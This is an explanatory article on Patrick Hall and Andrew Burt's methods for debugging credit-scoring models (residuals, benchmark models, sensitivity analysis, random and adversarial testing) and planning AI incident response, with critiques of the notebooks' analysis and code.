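# Patrick Hall on debugging machine learning models and defending them against attack

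## What did Hall and Burt argue, and about which models?

Model debugging means finding and fixing faults in the inner workings and predictions of a trained machine learning model. It goes beyond measuring the model's average accuracy. In 2019 and 2020 the data scientist Patrick Hall wrote a group of articles and code notebooks on the subject, some with the lawyer Andrew Burt. Hall was then directing data science products at H2O.ai, a machine learning software company, and Burt was chief privacy officer at the data company Immuta. By August 2020 both worked at bnh.ai, a law firm specialising in AI and analytics, and Hall also taught at George Washington University.

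Hall and Burt wrote about ordinary prediction models, which take one row of a table and return a number. A bank might use one to decide who gets a credit card. Hall's most distinctive claim is that the tools for finding a model's mistakes also help find or prevent attacks on it.

### The texts

Hall first made that claim in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. He had published it by 2 May 2019, when he posted a synopsis titled *Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!* (2019). In the full article, he describes six kinds of attack, such as tampering with the data a model learns from or copying a model by sending it many queries, and suggests defences against each.

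In September 2019 Hall and Burt wrote *Warning Signs* with the privacy lawyers Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon and Brenda Leong for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The four divided harms into informational harms, where information leaks out of a model, and behavioural harms, where someone manipulates what the model does. They warned that neither kind requires breaking into a database, because a model can carry traces of its training data long after training. They considered only malicious outsiders, whereas Hall's spring article discusses at some length the insiders, meaning employees, consultants and contractors, who can already edit the data or the code.

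Hall and Burt make their general case in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (2019), published on 12 December and addressed to executives and compliance staff as well as data scientists. Two later articles cover what an organisation should do once a model has gone wrong: *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), again for O'Reilly, and *Build Your AI Incident Response Plan… Before It's Too Late* (2020), in the August issue of Cyber Defense Magazine. Hall later returned to most of these themes in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), a 466-page book written with Curtis and Pandey.

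### The models and the credit data

A prediction model is a rule that uses inputs, the facts known about a case when a decision is due, to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. To train one, an analyst needs past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels.

Hall's running example uses a public table from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), which covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005. It has 23 inputs: credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and the repayment status, bill and amount paid for each of the six months from April to September. The label records whether a customer defaulted the next month, and about 22% did. The most important input is PAY_0, the repayment status for September. A −1 means that the customer paid on time, 1 means a one-month delay, 2 a two-month delay, and so on. In a teaching notebook, Hall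 (2017) interprets −2 as "no consumption" and 0 as "use of revolving credit".

Hall's models return a probability of default, so a lender has to choose a cutoff and treat everyone above it as a predicted defaulter. With the model in Hall's *Residual analysis for model debugging* (2019), a cutoff of 0.25 catches 61% of the customers who defaulted, and about half of the customers it flags defaulted. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 increases the share of flags that are correct to 68% but catches only 39% of the defaulters. Hall chose 0.25 because it gave the best F1 score, a kind of average of the share of defaulters caught and the share of flags that are correct, and remarked that someone could probably improve on the method.

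Another way to choose a cutoff is to start from the cost of each mistake. In another notebook, Hall (2020) counted accepting a customer who pays as a gain of 20,000 Taiwan dollars, rejecting such a customer as a loss of 20,000, accepting a defaulter as a loss of 100,000, and rejecting a defaulter as zero. If p is the probability of default, accepting a customer is worth 20,000(1 − p) − 100,000p on average, and rejecting the customer is worth −20,000(1 − p). Accepting is better whenever p is below 2/7, or about 0.29. That is close to the cutoff Hall reached by the other method, though a lender with different costs would get a different cutoff.

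The simplest model Hall trains is a linear one, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Its weights are easy to read. In the 2020 notebook, the weight on PAY_0, the latest month's repayment status, is 0.54, about six times the weight on the previous month's. The more complex model is a gradient boosting machine, or GBM, which Hall builds from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the last payment was more than a month late, and gives a prediction for each resulting group. A GBM adds up the predictions of many trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. It can pick up patterns that a linear model misses, but a hundred trees are too many for a person to read the way they can read a short list of weights.

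A monotonic constraint makes a GBM easier to follow by letting the prediction move in only one direction as a given input rises. XGBoost, which Hall used for his constrained model, defines an increasing constraint as f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, with all other inputs fixed. Under such a constraint on PAY_0, a longer delay can never lower a customer's predicted risk. Hall chose the direction for each input from the sign of its correlation with default in the data. The correlation for PAY_0 is 0.32, which is a reasonable guide. For the April bill it is −0.005, practically zero, but he imposed a direction there too, so some of the constraints rest on much weaker evidence than others.

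Figures from different notebooks are not directly comparable because Hall trained different models in each. A difference could come from the model, the customers or the inputs. The residual analysis notebook has a constrained GBM with 62 trees, each up to 15 levels deep, and tests it on 9,054 customers held back from training. The teaching notebook has an unconstrained GBM with trees up to four levels deep, and tests it on 8,940 customers. In the 2020 notebook, Hall leaves out sex, education, marital status and age, and uses the remaining inputs to train a linear model and both constrained and unconstrained GBMs.

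In the security article, Hall said his aim was to "brainstorm", called himself "no security expert", and kept to linear and tree-based models trained on fixed data. He knew that much of the academic work on machine learning security dealt with deep learning and with systems that keep learning in use, but he did not know many practitioners who were doing those things yet. Hall and Burt are less guarded in the December article, where they expect their debugging techniques to work on "almost any kind of ML-based predictive model". Both of the figures they use to illustrate this come from the credit example, so they demonstrate the techniques only for that case.

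### What the standard tests miss

Analysts usually judge a model by holding back some labelled cases, having the trained model predict them, and comparing the predictions with what happened. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst splits the data into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. An ROC curve plots the share of defaulters a model correctly flags against the share of reliable payers it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff.

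The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. According to Google's *Classification* course material, it is the probability that a model will rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The GBM in Hall's teaching notebook scores 0.78, which means it rates a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not 78% of the time.

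Hall and Burt argue that a good score of this kind misses much of what can go wrong when a model becomes part of a large, public-facing system. They list five failure modes. The first is opaqueness, because people who cannot tell what a model is doing will struggle to work out why it went wrong. They add that seeing inside a model does not make it trustworthy. Another is social discrimination, which an overall score can easily hide, because a model may rank customers well in general and still make far more mistakes about one group than about another.

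Another failure mode is security vulnerabilities, which let an attacker change a model's behavior, disable it or access its data. Privacy harms overlap with these. An outsider may recover information about individuals from a trained model, and a model may also infer something sensitive about a person from inputs that looked harmless. The last failure mode is model decay, where conditions drift away from those in the training data or a small change in the data supply disrupts the predictions.

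A test score would miss most of this. AUC summarizes performance on cases from the same source as the training data, so a test on customers from the same 2005 table cannot show how the model would fare in a later recession. A model that leaks its training data may also predict as well as one that does not. Hall and Burt give no figures in the December article for how often such failures occur or how many debugging would have caught.

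In the 2023 book, the chapter *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models* cites outside research in support. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a paper by 40 researchers at Google and other institutions, reported that models often behave unexpectedly badly in real use. The book also states the complaint more strongly than the 2019 article did. In *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, Hall and his co-authors write that overall AUC "tells us almost nothing" about discrimination, privacy harms or security weaknesses. They accept that test scores correlate with real-world performance, and Hall has continued to use them. In his notebooks he uses AUC, F1 and similar measures to choose models and cutoffs, and does the debugging in addition.

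Hall and Burt recommend four debugging methods. Sensitivity analysis means deliberately altering a model's inputs and seeing how its predictions change. Residual analysis examines the errors in individual predictions once the true outcomes are known. Benchmarking compares the complex model with a simple or already trusted one. In a security audit, an organisation tries known attacks on its own model, perhaps as part of hacking exercises it already runs. Data scientists then have to fix the problems they find with these methods and keep checking at regular intervals, because a model's accuracy, fairness and security can all change after it goes into use. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues had made the same point three months earlier, repeating a 2018 warning that no one can ever certify a model as free from risk.

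### Planning for failure

If no test can clear a model for good, some failures will get through, and the 2020 articles discuss how to respond to them. The timing helped their argument because the COVID-19 pandemic had just changed how people lived and spent, and the earlier data used to train models contained nothing like it.

Burt and Hall define an AI incident as any behaviour by a model that could cause harm, "expected or not". They point out that an incident in conventional software generally involves an attacker, whereas a wrong prediction is enough for an AI incident. Taken literally, the definition covers a huge number of events. At its chosen cutoff, the GBM in Hall's residual analysis notebook is wrong about 1,971 of its 9,054 test customers, and each error means either refusing someone who would have paid or accepting someone who will not. Burt and Hall anticipated the objection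 that their definition was too broad to be useful. They answered that organisations cannot prevent every incident, so they need to know which ones call for a serious response.

Hall and Burt propose two factors for deciding. One is preparedness, or how far the organisation foresaw the harm and limited it in advance. The other is materiality, a term from banking, which they define as the impact of an error multiplied by the probability that it occurs. Their example is a model that looks for malignant tumours in medical images. If doctors rely on the model alone, a patient can die because of a missed tumour, and materiality is high. If a radiologist also reviews the images, or patients also get blood tests, the same error does less damage. In practice the decision depends mostly on these two factors, because the definition by itself rules out so little.

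Preparation starts with a written plan that sets out who will respond, what they should do and how they will keep managers informed. Burt and Hall suggest starting from the guide to computer security incidents by NIST, the US standards agency, although NIST did not write it with AI in mind. The organisation should also keep an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems, monitor them all for odd behaviour, and look for weaknesses before an attacker does, either by having a team attack the system or by paying outsiders to report flaws. Its documentation should describe how each system normally behaves and what shutting it down would cost the business, because someone deciding in a hurry whether to switch off a lending model will need both.

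Burt and Hall also want models that people can interpret, since staff cannot contain an error they do not understand, and they want lawyers involved early. An incident may oblige a company to notify regulators or customers, and the US Federal Trade Commission can hold the company liable if its security was not reasonable. Burt and Hall say companies should report incidents publicly where they can so that others learn from them, as the security world already does with a shared database of software vulnerabilities, though they concede that legal liability may make this difficult.

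In the August article, Hall and Burt explain why an organisation cannot rely on its existing procedures alone. Banks practise model risk management, which involves testing models, keeping records of them, and having people outside the development team question the work. Hall and Burt think highly of it, but it does not specifically address attacks. Ordinary computer incident response covers attacks, but the usual signs of a break-in may be missing when an insider edits the training data or an outsider sends a model many queries. Their firm's free sample plan combines the two approaches and adds guidance on risks specific to AI.

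They base this advice mainly on their experience of drafting such plans for customers, so they were recommending something their firm sold. They mention more than 1,000 public reports of AI incidents, but they do not compare organisations that had a plan with organisations that had none. Their most practical argument concerns small companies, many of which lack the people, time and technology for full model risk management. A company that skips it is likely to have more incidents. Hall and Burt think such a company can do better by putting its limited resources into a response plan than by attempting heavy supervision while it builds its models.

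## What do a model's errors and a simpler model reveal?

A residual measures how wrong one prediction was. Hall and Burt warn that residuals can be hard to use for monitoring a model in real time because they depend on the true outcome, but analysts can always compute them during training, when they have the labels.

### Scoring one prediction

Hall mostly uses log loss as his residual. If p is the probability of default that the model gave, and y is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who paid, the residual is

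r = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a defaulter this reduces to −ln p, and for a payer to −ln(1 − p). In both cases it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A prediction of 0.5 scores 0.69 whatever the customer does. A confident prediction scores close to zero if it is right and several times 0.69 if it is wrong.

The largest residual in Hall's test data belongs to customer 983, a single man of 36 with a credit limit of 500,000 Taiwan dollars. In September he paid 81,690, slightly more than his August bill. The GBM gave him a 0.008 chance of default and he defaulted, so his residual is −ln(0.008015), or 4.83. If he had not defaulted, it would have been 0.008. The average residual over all 9,054 test customers is 0.426, compared with about 0.526 for a model that gave every customer the same 22% risk.

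Hall then used Shapley values, which divide a number among a model's inputs, to look for the inputs that had misled the model about this man. Analysts usually apply them to a prediction, but Hall applied them to the residual. For customer 983, the calculation starts from a baseline of about 1.79 for someone who defaults, and the inputs add the other 3.04. Of that 3.04, the September payment accounts for 0.61, the credit limit for 0.40, the August payment for 0.35, and PAY_0, the latest repayment status, for 0.31.

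Hall's two possible explanations are that the model relies too much on repayment statuses or that it lacks information it needs. The second seems more likely for this customer, because all six repayment statuses together account for only a third of what the inputs added, and the biggest contributions came from things any lender would consider good signs.

### Heavy reliance on PAY_0

One surprising default may just be bad luck, so Hall also counted errors across the whole test set. At his cutoff of 0.25, the results were:

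| | Defaulted | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted default | 1,207 | 1,192 |
| Model predicted payment | 779 | 5,876 |

Hall was concerned about the 1,192 false positives, because they could mean that many people who would repay a loan will not get one. That number depends heavily on the cutoff, though, and would fall to about 367 at a cutoff of 0.5.

He learned more by splitting the errors by PAY_0. These are the groups from −2 to 3:

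| PAY_0 | Share who defaulted | Share of defaulters caught | Share of payers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| −1 | 17% | 27% | 9% |
| 0 | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| 1 | 33% | 93% | 77% |
| 2 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The model predicts default for every customer whose payment is two or more months late. That prediction is right for 71% of customers who are two months late (PAY_0 = 2). Among customers whose latest status is good, the model misses most of those who go on to default. Hall concluded that the model puts too much emphasis on PAY_0, and he expected the problem to get worse in a recession, when more people with good records might suddenly stop paying.

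Hall suspected that the cause was a shortage of data on long delays. This is plausible for the longest delays, because default rates of exactly 25%, 50% and 75% at six, seven and eight months suggest that each group has only a few customers. The model cleared nobody with a delay of two months or more, but Hall's full table misleadingly gives a default rate of 50% for cleared customers in those groups. This is because his code adds a tiny number to the numerator and denominator of each fraction to avoid dividing by zero, which turns 0/0 into 0.5.

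The table shows how much the decisions depend on PAY_0, but not that they depend on it too much. A lender who rejects anyone with more than a 25% risk of default should reject nearly everyone in a group where 71% default, unless the other inputs can identify some much safer people. The model may also give these customers quite different probabilities, such as 0.4 and 0.9, that are both above the cutoff. To show that the reliance is excessive, Hall would need a model that relies less on PAY_0 and predicts at least as well, or data from a later period in which the GBM predicted badly.

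### Errors for men and women

Hall made the same comparison by sex. The GBM catches 65.5% of the men who default and 57.3% of the women who default. It wrongly flags 19.1% of the men who pay and 15.5% of the women who pay. Hall considered these error rates "fairly aligned", although men who pay are about 23% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women who pay.

He described the comparison as a supplement to a more rigorous analysis, not as proof of fairness. Hall and Burt repeat that similar errors are a good sign but do not mean the model is free of discrimination.

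Hall's own GBM shows why. Sex is one of its inputs, coded 1 for men and 2 for women. Its correlation with default is −0.04, so Hall's method for setting monotonic constraints gave sex a decreasing constraint. As a result, the model can never rate a woman as riskier than a man whose other inputs are identical. Nobody could discover that rule from the error rates. In the teaching notebook, Hall notes that regulations and best practice can prohibit demographic inputs in lending models, and says he includes them only for educational purposes.

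### Comparing the GBM with a linear model

Hall and Burt recommend checking that the complex model is better than the benchmark model before using the benchmark for debugging. The next step is to look at the cases that the complex model gets wrong and the benchmark gets right.

In the residual notebook, Hall's linear benchmark has an average log loss of 0.461, against 0.426 for the GBM. Assigning every customer the same risk would score about 0.526, so the linear model achieves roughly two-thirds of the GBM's improvement over that baseline. The gap is much smaller in the teaching notebook, where Hall's linear model scores 0.440 and his GBM 0.432. The customers and the GBMs differ between the notebooks, but how he prepared the inputs probably matters too. In the teaching notebook he treats repayment statuses as categories, so the linear model can learn a separate weight for each one. In the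 residual notebook, a single weight covers the whole scale from −2 to 8. Preparing the inputs poorly can weaken the benchmark and make a complex model look more worthwhile than it is.

Hall found 502 test customers whom the linear model classified correctly and the GBM misclassified. He thought the linear model was "obviously" better at representing something about these people. He suggested finding out what set them apart or blending the two models' predictions for scores in that range.

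The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. About 98% of the 502 customers are false alarms by the GBM, whose cutoff is 0.25, while the linear model's is 0.30. The median GBM score in the group is 0.298, so the GBM would have cleared about half of them at the linear model's cutoff. Hall also does not say how many customers only the GBM got right. Any two imperfect models will each get some cases right that the other gets wrong, so 502 means little without that number.

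The customers in this group did tend to have small bills, however. Their median September bill was about 415 Taiwan dollars, compared with 22,382 for all 30,000 customers, and their median September payment was zero. One of them, a 49-year-old woman, had no bills and made no payments in any of the six months, but her PAY_0 was 1. The GBM gave her a 0.34 chance of default and the linear model 0.28. The GBM may predict a higher risk when a payment is zero, even if the customer owes nothing. The teaching notebook has a similar group of 387 customers, also with small bills, where the two cutoffs are closer together, at 0.228 and 0.246. But Hall selected both groups by prediction errors, and nearly everyone in them paid. To find out whether the GBM overestimates the risk of barely used cards, he would have to check the default rate among all customers with such cards.

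*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) recommends comparing a model with more complex alternatives as well as simpler ones. A simpler benchmark tests whether the model's extra complexity is worth having, and a more complex one tests whether the model is missing patterns it could have learned.

### Using the benchmark on live predictions

Unlike residuals, a benchmark is useful before anyone knows the outcome. In his O'Reilly article, Hall proposes running the benchmark alongside the main model on each new case. If their predictions are too far apart, the lender can use the prediction from the benchmark, which is the more trusted model, or send the case to a person. The lender should also record the disagreement, which might be a sign of an attack. Hall adds that the benchmark needs protection too, since it is no use if someone has altered it.

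Hall does not say how large a gap is too large, so each lender would have to decide. Falling back on the benchmark also helps only if it is right more often than the complex model when the two disagree. In Hall's test, the linear model was right in 502 of the cases where one model predicted default and the other predicted payment. But without knowing how many of those cases the complex model got right, there is no way to tell whether falling back on the linear model would have reduced errors.

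Comparing the two models' decisions would also have caught only about a quarter of the GBM's mistakes, because the linear model was wrong about 1,469 of the 1,971 customers the GBM got wrong. When the models disagree, sending the case to a person is safer than automatically trusting the weaker model, provided the lender has the staff and they can judge these cases better.

### Decision trees that predict the residuals

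Hall also trained decision trees to predict the GBM's residuals. He reasoned that strong patterns in the errors would mean the model was too simple or was missing information. He trained one tree on the customers who paid and another on those who defaulted, and limited each to four levels so that people could read it. In cross-validation, each tree explained about 89% of the variation in the residuals (an R² of about 0.89).

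In the tree for customers who paid, the largest residuals occurred when a customer was at least two months late in September, had also been late in May and June, and had an August bill below 18,776.5 Taiwan dollars. Hall suggested using these conditions as a warning rule. When a new customer met them, the lender could use another model, ask a person to decide, predict the average default rate, or blank out some of the inputs before scoring the customer again.

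The high R² does not support his conclusion, because he separated the customers by outcome. Among customers who paid, the residual is −ln(1 − p), which depends only on the GBM's prediction, p. A tree that predicts these residuals is mostly reproducing the GBM's predictions, and it can do that well whether or not the GBM has missed anything.

Suppose a lender has two types of customer, with true default risks of 10% and 70%, and a model that gives each type exactly the right probability. Among customers who repay, the residuals are 0.11 for the first type and 1.20 for the second. A decision tree given the customer's type can predict these residuals with an R² of 1, even though the model's probabilities are already correct.

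The warning rule has the same problem. It picks out customers who paid despite high GBM scores, but the tree's training data left out the defaulters who met the same conditions, and they probably outnumbered those who paid. In Hall's test data, 71% of customers with a two-month delay defaulted, as did 74% of those with scores above 0.7. Assigning the average default rate of 22% to people who match the rule would put them below the cutoff, so the lender would accept a group in which most people may well default.

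A better test would train one tree on all the customers, using y − p as the residual. If the model's probabilities are right, this difference averages zero in every group, so a tree that can predict it in new data shows that the model has missed something. Pooling the customers but keeping log loss would not be enough, because even a perfect model has higher log loss where outcomes are harder to predict.

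### Repairing the model

Hall and Burt list seven kinds of repair. One is data augmentation, by which they mean adding training data that better represents the people the model will be used on. Another is using interpretable models or explanation tools, which make the rest of the debugging easier.

Model editing means changing a trained model by hand. It works best with models whose parts people can read separately. Sudjianto and Zhang describe one such family with the formula

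f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₗ(xⱼ, xₗ)

where g₀ is an overall average, each gⱼ is the effect of one input, and each gⱼₗ is the joint effect of two. If the effect of PAY_0 rose too sharply between one and two months, an analyst could flatten that part of the curve. The same change would be much harder in Hall's GBM, where PAY_0 can appear in many branches of 62 trees. The analyst would still have to test the edited model, because training fitted its other parts to work with the original curve.

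A model assertion applies a business rule to a model's predictions without changing the model. Hall and Burt's example is checking a customer's age when a model recommends showing them an alcohol advertisement. Another rule might check for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default. Hall's warning rule would also become an assertion if a lender adopted it. Assertions take effect immediately and need no retraining, but a bad rule can override good predictions.

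The fifth repair is to reduce discrimination by reweighting the training data, considering fairness when choosing a model and a cutoff, or adjusting the predictions afterwards. Hall and Burt also want data science teams to include people with a wider range of expertise and experience. The last two repairs are regular monitoring and anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs or predictions. Both are mostly ways to catch further problems after the model goes into service.

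Hall tried one repair in the teaching notebook. He had seen that the GBM struggled with customers who paid on time and then suddenly defaulted, so he added an input, the standard deviation of each customer's six monthly bills, hoping it would reveal financial instability. The AUC rose from 0.7804 to 0.7825, so the new model ranked about two more pairs in every thousand correctly.

The new input may not have caused even that small gain, because Hall also increased the maximum tree depth from four levels to six and reduced the share of inputs available to each tree from 90% to 85%. In an earlier version of the notebook, he acknowledged that the settings were only "nearly" the same. To isolate the effect of the new input, he would have had to train models with and without it on the same settings, preferably over several random splits of the data. Average log loss hardly changed, from 0.4318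 to 0.4317, and Hall did not check whether the new model made fewer mistakes about the customers who had prompted the change. He wrote in both versions of the notebook that a meaningful improvement would need more information, such as each customer's debt relative to income.

### Testing error analysis on known faults

The most direct way to test error analysis would be to plant faults in a model and count how many an analyst finds. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026 for a credit model like Hall's. The closest recent work is on error slices, which *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines as groups of similar cases whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend that banks do a similar search, by customer segment and by ranges of important inputs, but they do not measure how well it works.

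A high average loss does not always mean the model has a fault. If 71% of a group default and no input separates the defaulters from the rest, the best possible model will have an average log loss of about 0.60 in that group. That is well above the 0.426 average in Hall's test, so customers with a two-month delay could look like an error slice even if the GBM's probabilities were exactly right.

When researchers already know which slices are faulty, they can use those slices to score a search method. The measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten cases most likely to belong to each slice the method found and counts how many belong to a known faulty slice. It matches each known slice with the discovered slice that scores best and averages those scores. If the best matches for two known slices contained nine and five correct cases out of ten, the score would be 0.7.

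Outside such tests, there is usually no known correct answer to check results against. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a method for finding error slices and tests it on images, reports that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods. The researchers also repaired one slice, then measured accuracy on that slice, on others that overlapped with it and on others that did not. They concluded that repairing one slice can improve related ones, which suggests that several groups with high error rates may share a single cause.

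## What does changing the inputs reveal, and could an attacker use it?

Sensitivity analysis involves changing a model's inputs and studying its predictions. Unlike calculating residuals, it doesn't require the true outcomes, so an analyst can do it before anyone knows who will default. An outsider who can obtain predictions can do it too, and Hall recommends that lenders try it on their own models to learn what an attacker could learn.

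### Changing one customer's record

In the teaching notebook, Hall starts with the customer his GBM rates as safest, a married man of 42 with a predicted 0.038 chance of default. Changing his sex barely lowers the prediction, to 0.037, but changing PAY_0, his latest repayment status, to a two-month delay raises it to 0.589. The riskiest customer has a predicted chance of 0.907. Changing his sex raises it to 0.908, and changing his three-month delay to an on-time payment lowers it to 0.672.

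Hall calls the safest customer's jump "problematic for numerous reasons", but a few lines later he concludes that the model "appears stable". A large jump is reasonable in itself, since 71% of customers with a two-month delay defaulted in his residual analysis. The altered record is also odd, because it has the man two months late in September but not late in August, and still includes his September payment of 50,012 Taiwan dollars. Some customers in the table have a status that changes this abruptly, but the model has probably seen few who were also paying so much.

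The tests that changed sex show only that two predictions hardly depend on that input directly. Other inputs could still carry similar information, and predictions for other customers might respond differently. Hall admits that four test cases are "woefully inadequate" for a real model and recommends automating the tests across many customers and combinations of inputs.

### Average and individual curves

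Partial dependence extends the what-if test to everyone. The analyst sets one input to the same value for all customers, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For PAY_0, the partial dependence at a value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with PAY_0 set to v)

where f is the model, xᵢ is the record of customer i, and n is the number of customers. In a notebook on sensitivity analysis, Hall (2019) calculated it for a constrained GBM on 9,054 test customers:

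| PAY_0 set to | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 |
| −2 | 0.165 |
| −1 | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.557 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.557 |

Almost all of the increase comes between zero and two months. The longest delay in the data is eight months, but Hall tested delays of up to ten and the prediction stayed flat. A decision tree gives the same answer for every value beyond its last split, and the monotonic constraint stops the prediction from falling at long delays, where there are few customers in the data. Hall thought this was reasonable, but suggested that a lender could pass such customers to a person or a simpler set of rules.

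He was more worried about missing values. The training data has none, so the model could not learn what a missing status means. It gives a missing status the same prediction as the best status, so anyone able to blank out PAY_0 could make a late payer look safe.

This also undermines one of Hall's proposals for reducing the model's reliance on PAY_0, a rule that blanks out some values when the model scores a customer. Blanking out a two-month delay would cut the average prediction from 0.557 to 0.165. Before using the rule, the lender would have to retrain the model on records with missing values, which Hall also suggests.

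Hall also calculated that average log loss among customers who paid rose from 0.17 with PAY_0 at zero to 0.81 when he set it to a two-month delay for all of them. He took this as evidence that the model overemphasises PAY_0. But he kept the old outcomes, although nobody knows how many of these customers would still have paid if they really had been two months late. Any model that uses PAY_0 sensibly would therefore do worse on them. For the same reason, log loss among the defaulters fell from 1.52 to 0.48.

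Partial dependence is an average, so its curve is flat if a change raises the risk for half of the customers and lowers it equally for the rest. Individual conditional expectation, or ICE, avoids this by drawing a separate curve for each customer. Hall drew ICE curves for 11 customers, spaced from the lowest prediction to the highest. Their shapes were similar to the average curve, so he concluded that PAY_0 probably did not interact strongly with other inputs. However, 11 curves are few for 9,054 customers, and his next test did find interactions.

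### Searching for extreme predictions

An adversarial example is an input that causes a model to make a strange or wrong prediction, whether an attacker built it or a tester found it. To find some, Hall started with the customer whose ICE curve had moved the most, a 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars and a two-month delay. The model gave her a 0.595 chance of default. He then tried ten values for each of four inputs (PAY_0, July repayment status, September payment and August payment). Across the 10,000 combinations, the predictions ranged from 0.027 to 0.609.

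Hall concluded that the model was vulnerable to attack. The search found changes that would lower this customer's score a lot, but none that would raise it much, because her real score was already close to the maximum.

None of the 10,000 rows is a record the bank could hold. Hall's code spaces the ten values evenly over a range slightly wider than the data, which produces repayment statuses such as −2.2 and 5.06 on a scale that has only whole numbers. Rounding them would probably change little, since the model treats −1.5 and −1 alike. The payments are a bigger problem because, apart from zero, the smallest September payment he tried was about 105,700 Taiwan dollars and the smallest August payment about 147,100, while her September bill was 19,012. The three rows he lists with the lowest predictions all have September payments above 500,000.

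Hall noticed that some payments exceeded the credit limit and called those combinations "likely unrealistic". He still recommended recording the extreme rows and watching for similar ones in live data. That would catch obvious forgeries, but the lender would get a more useful list if the search were limited to whole-number statuses and plausible payments.

He also reported that low payments alone could lead to high predictions, and Hall and Burt interpret a chart in their December article similarly. The charts in Hall's notebook do not support this, because they plot the highest prediction for each pair of payments across all the repayment statuses he tried, including very long delays. A high prediction at low payments could therefore be mostly due to the delays. The woman's real payments were already small, at 1,326 and 1,355 dollars, and cutting them to zero could have added at most 0.014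 to her score.

### A million random customers

Guided searches only explore the inputs an analyst thinks of, so Hall also ran a random attack, which feeds a model large amounts of random data. Hall and Burt recommend it to people who do not know where to begin, partly because it can expose software bugs. Hall generated a million rows, with each input ranging up to a third beyond the values in the data.

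A mistake in the code makes this test much smaller than it looks. For each input, the code picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the input to

xⱼ = aⱼ + u(bⱼ − aⱼ)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the ends of that input's range. But it resets the random seed before every input, so each row has the same u for all 23 of them. If one input is near the top of its range, so are all the others. The million rows lie on a single straight line, which runs from the lowest value of everything to the highest value of everything.

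The first row describes a 94-year-old who was 9.7 months late in all six months but paid more than a million Taiwan dollars in September. No row combines a long delay with a small payment, the combination a lender would most want to test.

Hall then made a second version with missing values, which moves rows off the line. His chart labels it as 33% missing, but the code blanks out 15% of the values. The predictions in this version range from 0.001 to 0.994, and Hall concluded that missing values have a notable effect. Some rows support this directly. For example, blanking out only the 94-year-old's July and August bills raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.70.

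The overall comparison between the two versions is harder to interpret. In the first version, long delays always come with huge payments, which push the prediction the other way. Blanking out a payment removes that opposing effect, and the September payment is missing from all three of the highest-scoring rows he lists. Setting the seed only once would have given each input its own random values and made the versions easier to compare.

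### What an attacker can change

In his O'Reilly article, Hall distinguishes two attacks that feed a model false inputs. In an adversarial example attack, an attacker builds a record, which may look random, to get the prediction they want. In an impersonation attack, they copy the details of a real person or type of person the model favours. Hall's example is someone who learns which customers a casino gives free rooms to, then falsifies their own information to match. Attackers might learn what works by trial and error, by tricking staff, or by experimenting on a copy of the model.

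In the credit example, an ordinary applicant can falsify little, because the bank itself records the repayment statuses, bills and payments. Customers might lie about their age, education or marital status, but when Hall searched 10,000 combinations of the demographic inputs, he found much smaller swings and judged impersonation potentially less damaging. Customers can also change their recorded payments by paying more, but that is what the lender wants. The most damaging changes Hall found would require an insider or someone who had broken into the bank's records.

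Other credit models depend more on what borrowers say. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked a neural network trained on loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. These records have to obey certain rules. For example, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

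The researchers first let the attack change any field and then discarded the impossible records. On average, only 3.7 records that changed the model's decision remained. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, that number rose to 2,071. When they also blocked changes to anything a borrower cannot control, such as credit bureau records, it rose to 2,832, or about 11% of the test loans. This last increase probably occurred because leaving those fields unchanged avoided breaking other rules.

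If Hall's search finds only impossible records, the model may still be unsafe, because a search that follows the rules from the start may find many possible ones. *CaFA* (2025), another attack of this kind, also reports more feasible successes with less effort than earlier methods.

Realistic limits on what an attacker can change can also protect a model. On a set of online card transactions, Zeng and colleagues found that blocking changes to fields outside the attacker's control cut the number of successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied heavily on those fields. Hall's credit model is probably closer to this case for an ordinary applicant.

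Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, found less damage on Lending Club data. They let attackers change only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and use, loan purpose and postcode. AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88 for most combinations of model and attack. Their main attacks altered only the records of people who later defaulted, since those applicants have something to hide. This restriction may be one reason the damage was smaller. They still let each number change by up to a tenth of its range, which for income could be more than a lender would believe, and they acknowledge that their attacks leave out the checks lenders make.

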